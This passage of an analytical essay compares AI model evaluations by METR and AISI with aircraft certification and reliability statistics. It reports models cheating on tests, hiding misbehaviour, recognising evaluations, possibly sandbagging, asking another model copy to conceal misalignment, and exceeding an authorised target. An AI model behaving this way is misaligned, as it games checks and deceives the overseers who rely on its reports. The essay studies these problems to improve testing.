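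METR calculates its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling at random its groups of related tasks, the tasks in each group and the attempts at each task, and fitting the curve again each time. A wide interval means that a somewhat different selection of tasks could have given a very different horizon.

### Three results for one model

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to get a better score. It detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested on ReAct, a harness in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In some runs, Sol obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer instead of solving the problem. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

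| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The highest estimate is about four and a half doublings above the lowest, which equals more than two and a half years of progress at the pace METR first measured.

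METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview under that rule. But a run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. The figure for honest work probably lies between the figure with all such runs counted as failures and the figure with all of them counted as successes, if the reviewers caught most of the cheating and the sample of tasks was fair.

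Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so it was not a neutral compromise.

The choice of rule also depends on what the number is for. A company that wants working software has good reason to count cheating as failure. Someone who worries about a model escaping human control would want to know that it can find and exploit weaknesses in its surroundings, which a score of zero would not show. But a full pass is misleading too, because exploiting a bug may be much easier than the 20-hour engineering job the task was supposed to represent.

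METR adds that task wording and harness prompts can affect how often a model cheats. The 11.3-hour figure may therefore partly reflect METR's instructions.

Seven months earlier, METR had produced a usable result for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the improvement to be in line with the existing trend.

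### Why the top of the scale is unstable

Even if Sol had not cheated, METR would have had trouble measuring a model this capable. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and none takes more than 30. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a test suite needs tasks that the model fails. Without them, evaluators can tell that the task length at which the model succeeds half the time is long, but they can't estimate it.

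A few tasks can change the estimated time horizon considerably. As a simplified example, suppose that $\beta$ is 0.6 and that five 16-hour tasks alone determine the position of the curve. A model that solves two of them has a 50% horizon of about 8 hours. Solving three raises the horizon to about 31 hours, and solving four raises it to about 160. If the model solves all five, the horizon has no finite value. METR fits the curve to all its tasks, so one more success would change its actual estimate less than in this example, but the curve becomes similarly sensitive once a model passes most of the longest tasks.

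Failures on short tasks can then raise the estimated horizon. The formula predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Fitting those failures flattens the curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results.

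Removing the tasks that METR has made public lowered the same model's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Five AI research engineering tasks accounted for almost all of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at that kind of work. Lee gives the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, and METR has warned since May that this suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

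The human times are also uncertain. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated on the whole, because extreme values in noisy data are often partly due to chance. One method of correcting for this would lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

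Another correction has the opposite effect. METR uses only the successful human attempts, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. It remains untested whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the doubling time too.

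Equal steps on the time-horizon scale may also not be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

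The trend across many models is thus better established than the number for any one of them, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know about that particular model.

### What METR concluded about AI research

METR still judged that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible, and that its abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It also did not believe that Sol met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, the higher of two levels in OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts the model below "High", the lower level.

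Most of the evidence for this came from outside METR's test, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with METR and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend is weak evidence here because an outside evaluation is meant partly to find out whether a new model departs from it. The benchmark scores came from the company that wanted to release the model.

It would be a mistake, though, to dismiss the conclusion, because it was a modest one.

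Unlike much research, METR's tasks are well specified and a computer can mark them. In earlier work, METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests did. Even a time horizon of several days on tidy software tasks would therefore not have shown that a model could run a research programme.

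METR's later work has moved towards answering that question more directly. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks. One was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. Anthropic could review and edit METR's text before METR approved it. Anthropic says in the model's *System Card* (2026) that its internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this.

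METR also examined internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks almost twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's index, the speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, which would put AI's contribution somewhat below a doubling, but it considered both estimates very uncertain. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful.

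*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presented METR's new capability measurements of public models. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are consistent with METR's earlier finding that models do worse on messier tasks.

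### How this compares with a flight test point

In a certification flight test, the FAA's team accepts the instruments before the flight, and the crew knows how far it may deviate from the planned conditions. METR also had a test procedure and a rule for handling cheating before it tested Sol. But reviewers had to decide afterwards which runs counted as cheating, and applying the usual rule gave a number that METR didn't trust. The suite was unreliable in the range where Sol's result might have fallen.

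An AI developer also has less reason than an aircraft manufacturer to complain about poor elicitation. A clumsy test pilot will usually make an aeroplane look worse than it is, so the manufacturer has good reason to find out why and fly again. A badly chosen harness makes a model look less capable, which in a test for dangerous capabilities makes it look safer. Some errors in flight testing also make an aeroplane look better than it is, as when a test pilot unconsciously compensates for poor handling.

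The harness can affect results even for a model that is already close to a benchmark's maximum score. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that Sol scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, when it worked alone, and 91.9 in a mode that shares the work among several subordinate agents. The gain of about three points closes more than a quarter of the gap to a perfect score.

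METR tries to limit the problem by tuning the harness on separate tasks and checking that the model had a large enough reasoning budget. These steps can reveal a poor set-up, but they can't show that no better one exists. A high score, if the model got it without cheating, is therefore stronger evidence that the model has an ability than a low score is that the model lacks it.

A model might also do badly on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR checked GPT-5 for this by using AI to review the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming strategically, but it found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about the model also made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

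### When a model recognises the test

Unlike an aeroplane on a certification flight, a language model can sometimes distinguish a test from ordinary use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

In a September 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming in tests. They then tested the models in more than 180 environments that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions by one of the models, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%.

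However, the models' written reasoning often showed that they recognised an alignment test. In one experimental training run, the rate of this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found causal evidence that awareness made covert actions less common and lack of awareness made them more common, so they couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

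This makes it hard to compare a model before and after training. If misbehaviour falls while awareness of being tested rises, the model may have improved, or it may have become better at recognising tests. Counting how often a model writes about being tested gives only a minimum for its awareness, since it could recognise a test without mentioning it.

METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in Sol but gave no rate, so nobody can compare this observation with the 2025 figures. Sol also cheated often and sometimes tried to conceal misbehaviour, so awareness of the test didn't ensure good behaviour in its case.

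METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly. OpenAI had monitored its internal use of the model, found incidents and shared them with METR, and it had avoided training the model to make its chain of thought look better. METR reasoned that these practices would probably also have exposed more serious tendencies, such as systematically seeking power or pretending to share OpenAI's aims.

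That inference is reasonable for tendencies that would be as visible as the cheating was, but weaker for those a model hides well, because finding many obvious faults doesn't show how often a search finds hidden ones. METR recognises this difficulty and says it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. One incident OpenAI reported already involved an attempt to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment.

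METR doesn't think a traditional pre-deployment evaluation could determine whether models are learning to evade monitoring. To do so, outside testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR has since proposed that developers let it analyse their internal incidents and examine whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour.

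## Whether the thing tested is the thing released: Claude Mythos Preview and aircraft conformity

METR received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, but outside testers sometimes have only an earlier version. In spring 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results for two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The first completed a long simulated cyberattack in 3 of 10 attempts and the second in 6 of 10. If the released version differs from the one tested, someone has to work out whether the results still apply. Aviation's conformity rules assign that job to the applicant.

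### How the FAA establishes conformity

A test aircraft must match its type design, which consists mainly of drawings, specifications, and information on dimensions, materials and processes. Under 14 CFR 21.33, the applicant must check that the materials meet the specifications, that the parts match the drawings, and that construction and assembly follow the design. Unless the FAA authorises an exception, the applicant must show all this before presenting an aircraft for testing, and may not change the aircraft between that showing and the test. Section 21.35 repeats the condition for flight tests and requires the applicant to stop flying after finding a fault that could make further data meaningless.

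eCFR's *§ 21.53 Statement of conformity* requires the applicant to submit a written statement for every aircraft or part that it presents for tests. The FAA's form for this, *Statement of Conformity* (2011), has spaces for the serial numbers of the aircraft, the engine, the propeller hub and the propeller blades.

Inspectors then check the claim. The FAA's type certification order requires the applicant to inspect 100% of each test article, and government inspectors validate that work by reinspecting some of it. How closely they look depends on the quality of the applicant's paperwork, how well their results agree with the applicant's, and the size and complexity of the job. FAA engineers tell them which features are critical to the test result. When inspectors check how a part is installed, they also record its software version. No certification ground or flight test may begin until the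 aircraft or part has passed an FAA conformity inspection.

Test aircraft often differ from the design. The FAA's flight test guide allows this if the applicant clearly shows that the difference does not matter for the particular test. The guide's example is the slip-resistant surface that passengers walk on when they escape over a wing. If it is missing during performance and handling tests, the applicant must show that its presence would not have affected the measurements, since a rough patch on top of a wing could plausibly disturb the airflow. The same omission would hardly matter in a test of the cabin pressure system.

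Test equipment may make an aircraft too heavy to fly at the lowest weight for which the applicant wants approval. If engineers can't clearly deduce the result at that weight from flights at higher weights, the crew should repeat the test on a production aircraft.

These rules put the burden of proof on the applicant. If nobody knows whether a deviation affects a test, the applicant hasn't met the condition. But the ban on changes covers only the time before the test, so a manufacturer can still alter the design afterwards, as Boeing did late in the development of the 737 MAX. Earlier results may then no longer apply.

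### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI described its first tests in April, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The main test was The Last Ones, a cyber range, or simulated computer network for practising attacks. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. Across ten attempts it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview couldn't finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of computers that control industrial equipment.

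In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

The success rate on The Last Ones doubled, but ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to rule out chance. Fisher's exact test shows how surprising such a gap would be if the two checkpoints were equally good. There were 20 attempts and 9 successes altogether. If the choice of checkpoint made no difference, the successes would be scattered at random among the attempts, and the probability that exactly $k$ of them belonged to the newer checkpoint would be

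$$P(k)=\frac{\binom{10}{k}\binom{10}{9-k}}{\binom{20}{9}}$$

For $k=6$ this is 0.15. The probability of six or more is 0.185, and an equally uneven split in favour of the older checkpoint is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.37. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in more than a third of such comparisons. A 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 12 percentage points in favour of the older checkpoint to 60 in favour of the newer one.

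AISI had more evidence than these counts. If the older checkpoint also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.21 for that range alone, and an exact test that combines the two ranges gives 0.07. AISI also recorded how many steps each model completed as it used more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Step counts are more informative than completions because they give more credit to an attempt that fails at step 31 than to one that fails at step 5. In a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, Mythos Preview completed the six longest every time. The April post has no matching figure, so this result shows how capable the model was but not that it had changed.

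AISI is probably right that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates, but the published counts don't prove this for The Last Ones. The counts do show that the newer checkpoint could finish Cooling Tower. Even if the older checkpoint failed all ten attempts, it might still have been capable of finishing, because a model with a 25% chance of success on each attempt would fail ten in a row about one time in 18.

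Under a rule like the FAA's, a developer who wanted to treat the two checkpoints as interchangeable would have to show that the difference between them had no consequence. The p-value of 0.37 doesn't show that, because a test with a small sample can fail to detect a real difference. If both checkpoints really succeeded 45% of the time, testers would need roughly 420 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of demonstrating, at the usual 5% level, that their success rates were within 10 percentage points of each other. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so the 840 attempts could take up to 84 billion tokens.

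### Which checkpoint Anthropic released

The newer checkpoint was apparently the released one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from a much stronger version that Anthropic made available on 7 April to its partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. It identifies the April version as the one that finished Cooling Tower.

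Anthropic reported in the model's system card that outside testers had assessed the cyber skills of "an early snapshot". The snapshot solved a simulated corporate network but failed on a range with industrial equipment. Anthropic's account closely resembles AISI's, except that it doesn't name the testers and estimates that a human would need over 10 hours, not 20, to solve the first range. Anthropic concluded that the failure on the second range limited how much the model had improved. If the testers were AISI's, that limit no longer applied to the version Anthropic was releasing.

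The mismatch probably didn't change the release decision. Anthropic's own tests, which used the final snapshot unless it stated otherwise, found that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic restricted access for that reason. It described the outside results as a lower bound.

The difference between the early checkpoint and the April version of Mythos Preview confused the public debate. Some sceptics argued that Mythos Preview was no better at cyberattacks than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that this was roughly true of the early checkpoint, which some benchmarks had used. AISI's results fit that account, since GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. On Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks, the April version was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about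 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

### What else has to match

A model with the same weights can perform very differently in a test and in use. To conform in the aviation sense, the tested system would have to match the released one in at least six respects, or the developer would have to show that the differences didn't matter.

- Weights. The two Mythos Preview checkpoints differed here. A developer can verify a match exactly, by comparing the files.
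- System prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on its own chat site, claude.ai, the safety instructions in the prompt improved its handling of harmful requests.
- Safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, its system card of June 2026, classifiers on that model detect cyber requests and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore performs much like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, while Mythos 5, the form with looser safeguards, does far better.
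- Tools. A model that can run code can build its own search programs and simulators in the middle of a task.
- Harness, including how much of the model's earlier reasoning it keeps between steps.
- Reasoning budget. AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens per task in its set of shorter cyber tasks. Without that limit, the best models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon for them.

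The harness made a large difference when the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. This benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, and ARC Prize published both scores on the same day.

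In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can build on earlier work. The two headline scores came from different levels of reasoning effort, so it is fairer to compare scores within each row.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
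|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort mattered a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, the model unexpectedly did better with no reasoning than with a little. A developer who tried different effort settings only in the Provider Adapter would wrongly conclude that the setting does not matter, so varying one component at a time and adding up the effects is not enough. The adapter was also cheaper at every effort level, costing $17,332 at maximum effort compared with $26,098 for the Standard harness.

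The right harness depends on the claim. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers under the same conditions, and the adapter to find out what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. For a customer who will use those features, the adapter is closer to the released product. OpenAI had already made this case for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

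Comparisons that mix results from the two harnesses are misleading. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by the technology news site TNW, traces the figures in one widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, to different harnesses. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges that it had published the comparison without that caveat. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra still scored eight times as high as Sol.

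### Mismatches by accident and by design

TNW's comparison was a mistake. The use of an early Mythos Preview snapshot looks more like a result of timing, since outside testers who need weeks before a release may have to start before training is finished. In other cases, a developer or tester deliberately chooses a version for testing that differs from the one released.

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. Its announcement included a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. That score put Maverick in second place, but it came from an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation. Meta had mentioned this in the announcement, but many readers missed it until users noticed that the leaderboard version gave long answers full of emojis and the downloadable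 one didn't. LMArena criticised Meta for not making the customisation clearer, then added the released version to its rankings, where it came 32nd.

Under the flight test guide's rule, the customisation would clearly have failed conformity, because it affected what the test measured. It might have been harmless in a test of arithmetic. Disclosing the customisation wasn't enough to solve the problem, because more people saw the score than saw the note explaining it.

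Testers can also deliberately test a version of a model that looks more dangerous than the released product. If a model refuses to help with a weapon, the tester learns little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusal. Developers therefore test versions without safeguards and give some outside testers, including government bodies, access to them. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups develop chemical or biological weapons, although it didn't think the model crossed its threshold for novel ones.

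This resembles the cabin pressure test, in which engineers prefer a leaky aircraft with a late warning. Both tests are useful because the testers know in which direction the mismatch biases the result. But removing safeguards gives an upper bound on danger only if nothing else in the test lowers the result. A model without safeguards may still look weaker than the released one if it has a poor harness or too few tokens. AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens has this effect, and AISI says its figures understate what the models can do. It keeps the limit so that results stay comparable over time.

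Results obtained without safeguards are harder to interpret in propensity evaluations, because the safeguards may partly determine how the system behaves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a new test Sol, running without production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. The comparison is fair only if Astra also ran without them. Even then, Sol's users couldn't infer from the 48% how often the product they had would do the same.

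### What developers disclose about the version tested

Anthropic's 2026 system cards have a general rule about which version of a model was tested, with exceptions. In the Mythos Preview card, results come from the final snapshot with safeguards unless the text states otherwise. The exceptions include the outside cyber tests, outside tests of AI research skills, some tests on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and parts of the alignment assessment. The section on external testing gives no details of METR's and Epoch AI's work except that they tested the model before release.

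The exceptions could mislead readers in either direction. The early snapshot was probably weaker at cyberattacks than the released model, so those results were too reassuring. But Anthropic reports that all the severe incidents it observed, in which the model took reckless measures to finish a task, involved earlier versions. Readers who applied those incidents directly to the released model might have judged it too harshly.

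The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is clearer. Anthropic explains that the two have the same weights but different safeguards, and says in each section which one it tested. It uses Mythos 5.1 to measure underlying ability and Fable 5.1 to represent what the general public gets. Outside evaluators may receive versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

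In the summary, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having more permissive safeguards than Fable 5.1 in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but in the section on evaluation methods it describes the same configuration as having none. To interpret a test of whether the model will help with a cyberattack, a reader would need to know which description applied.

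## The Boeing 787 battery and the limits of finite testing

In January 2013, the lithium-ion batteries of two Boeing 787s failed nine days apart. Boeing had estimated that cells in this type of battery would vent, releasing gas or electrolyte, about once in 10 million flight hours, but the whole 787 fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours by then. *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the incident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains how Boeing and its suppliers arrived at that estimate. Much of the fault lay in reading too much into a few good results.

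The first failure happened in Boston on 7 January. Cleaners on a parked Japan Airlines 787 noticed smoke, and a mechanic found flames at the battery that starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity. On 16 January, an All Nippon Airways 787 made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan after its main battery, which was the same model, failed in flight. The FAA then grounded the American 787s.

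### The tests before certification

Lithium-ion batteries were new to large airliners, so the FAA wrote nine special conditions for the 787's batteries. Boeing hired the French company Thales to supply the power conversion system, and Thales hired the Japanese manufacturer GS Yuasa to design and build the batteries. Each battery has eight cells.

A short circuit inside a cell can cause thermal runaway, in which the cell's heat speeds up the reactions that produce it. Boeing recognised that the runaway might spread from one cell to the next. To test this, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged battery in November 2006. The cell heated up and gave off smoke, and the neighbouring cells got warmer but didn't vent. From this test and the service record of similar cells, Boeing concluded that a short circuit would affect only one cell and wouldn't cause a fire.

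The test battery was a preproduction design with a different arrangement of vents. Unlike the batteries on the aircraft, it had no electrical ground connection. GS Yuasa ran the test at a temperature typical of the equipment bay in flight, rather than at the battery's maximum operating temperature of 158°F (70°C). This was a development test that the FAA hadn't required, so it wasn't subject to the conformity inspections that apply to certification tests. Boeing nevertheless used the result in its safety assessment for certification.

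After the two incidents, investigators repeated the nail test under different conditions. The NTSB worked with Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a product testing company, and the Japan Transport Safety Board ran three tests of its own.

| Investigators | Ground connection | Temperature | Did the runaway spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Transport Safety Board | No | 86°F | No |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | Yes | 86°F | Yes |
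| Japan Transport Safety Board | Yes | 158°F | Yes |
| NTSB and UL | No | 158°F | Yes, to all the other cells |

Four tests are too few to show how much each factor matters. But the only battery in which the runaway didn't spread was the one tested in conditions most like GS Yuasa's. In the terms of the FAA's flight test guide, GS Yuasa had tested far from the critical condition, and nobody had shown that the result would hold there.

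The battery also passed abuse tests at 158°F. GS Yuasa short-circuited its terminals, overcharged it for 25 hours and discharged it to zero volts, and no cell went into thermal runaway. These results supported the protections against electrical abuse, but they gave no evidence about whether a runaway would spread, because none had started.

There had been two warnings. In November 2006, a development battery caught fire at Securaplane, which made the charger, and investigators suspected an internal short circuit followed by overcharging of at least one other cell. In July 2009, a cell vented during a test of the complete electrical system. GS Yuasa and Thales changed the design after each event. A post on a system safety mailing list, *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, argues that the two events undermined the assumptions in Boeing's assessment. The argument is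 convincing for the 2006 fire, but the 2009 event is harder to interpret because the runaway stayed in one cell, as Boeing had assumed it would. The NTSB objects to counting this as confirmation of Boeing's assumption because the test was not designed to find out whether a runaway would spread.

### Checking the prediction against two failures

The estimate of one venting in 10 million flight hours came from about 14,000 large industrial cells that GS Yuasa had already sold. They had a similar design, and none had failed. Boeing could then ask how likely the events of January 2013 would have been if the estimate had been right. At a rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour, the expected number of ventings in 52,000 hours is

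$$\mu = 52{,}000 \times 10^{-7} = 0.0052$$

If ventings happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of two or more is

$$P(N\geq 2) = 1-e^{-\mu}(1+\mu) \approx \frac{\mu^2}{2} \approx 1.35\times10^{-5}$$

That is about 1 in 74,000. Every 787 carries two of these batteries, so if the estimate was per battery rather than per aircraft, the fleet had twice as much exposure and the probability is about 1 in 19,000.

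Two failures this early are very hard to attribute to chance, even though an airliner has so many parts with predicted failure rates that a few will probably fail more often than predicted. The observed rate was one venting per 26,000 hours, about 385 times the prediction, and even the lower end of a 95% confidence interval is about 47 times the prediction. If both failures had a common cause, they weren't independent and the Poisson calculation doesn't apply, but in that case the prediction left out that cause.

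### How much a clean run can rule out

A similar calculation gives the general limit on what testers can conclude from a run without failures. Suppose that each of $n$ independent trials fails with the same probability $p$. The probability that all of them pass is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is so high that this probability is below 5%, testers who have seen $n$ passes can reject that value of $p$ at the usual 95% level. The highest value they can't reject satisfies

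$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

and taking logarithms gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For a machine that runs continuously, $n$ counts hours instead of trials. If the machine fails once during the run, the bound rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

| Test without failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 hours | 1 in 100 per hour |
| 1,000 conversations | 3 in 1,000 per conversation |
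| 30 million hours | 1 in 10 million per hour |
| 3 billion hours | 1 in a billion per hour |

The FAA's 150 or 300 hours of reliability flying can therefore rule out only fairly common faults. The 3 billion hours at the other end of the table would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft a thousand years to fly, at 3,000 hours per aircraft per year.

For an eight-cell battery to vent less than once in 10 million hours, each cell must vent less than once in 80 million. Under the rule, showing this takes 240 million cell-hours without a failure, or just under two years of continuous use for GS Yuasa's 14,000 industrial cells. GS Yuasa may therefore have had enough data, but applying it to an aircraft was the weak step. The NTSB considered the company's statistical method normal for the industry, but found no documented comparison of how hard the cells worked in the two settings. For example, the industrial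 cells had never gone through repeated changes of altitude.

Two papers in 1993 worked out what the limit means for software. The first, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system that may fail with a probability of at most $10^{-9}$ on a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than $10^{-9}$ per hour. Testers who ran one copy would wait an average of $10^{10}$ hours, or 1.14 million years, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

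Butler and Finelli then look for ways around this, such as fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. In an earlier experiment, removing six bugs had cut one program's failures from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. Even if that trend continued perfectly, the program would need 23 bugs removed to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

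Another way is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers often make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program, in which versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Testing can't confirm that failures are independent when the programs are very reliable, because joint failures are then too rare to observe. If they happened once in 10 million hours, testers could run the system for a century and probably see none.

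The second paper, by Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reaches much the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. Suppose the testers begin with no reason to favour one failure rate over another. If the system then runs for $t$ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another $s$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

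so it has an even chance of lasting as long again as it has lasted already. Anyone who wants better odds has to bring in evidence from outside the test. Safety standards have partly absorbed this. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognising that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate the very highest levels of reliability.

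### Reaching one in a billion by analysis

Aviation nevertheless uses such numbers. Under the harmonised requirements for 14 CFR 25.1309, the rule on equipment and systems, a failure that would normally destroy the aircraft must have an average probability below $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. For a hazardous failure, one that might seriously injure or kill a few people, the limit is $10^{-7}$. Manufacturers usually show compliance with a safety assessment. Engineers list the ways a system's functions could be lost or go wrong and classify each by severity. They trace how the failure of each part would affect the aircraft and which combinations of failures could cause each serious outcome.

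The small numbers come from multiplying the failure probabilities of separate parts. Suppose that an aircraft loses a function only if two pumps fail in the same hour, and that each pump fails once in 100,000 hours. Engineers can check that rate by running pumps for a total of about 300,000 hours without a failure. If the pumps fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as contaminated fluid, the aircraft will lose the function about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli consider independence a reasonable assumption for hardware in separate boxes with separate power supplies, though even there nobody can prove it by testing.

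An assessment can also leave out a path to disaster. Boeing's analysis identified overcharging as the only known way for the 787's battery to catch fire, and Boeing required protections that would make overcharging a one-in-a-billion event. It classed an internal short circuit as a cause of smoke only. The overcharging protections could have worked perfectly and still not prevented the fire in Boston. The NTSB, quoted by the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal, found that the incident happened because Boeing failed to design for the worst effects of a short circuit and the FAA failed to notice.

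Under the guidance Boeing had used, engineers who couldn't fully justify a critical assumption were supposed to build extra caution into the analysis or the design. Boeing did this after the incidents by putting each battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a duct to the outside of the aircraft, so that the aircraft should be safe even if every cell burned. The aircraft's safety now depends much less on estimates of how often a cell fails.

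### What 1,000 clean conversations show

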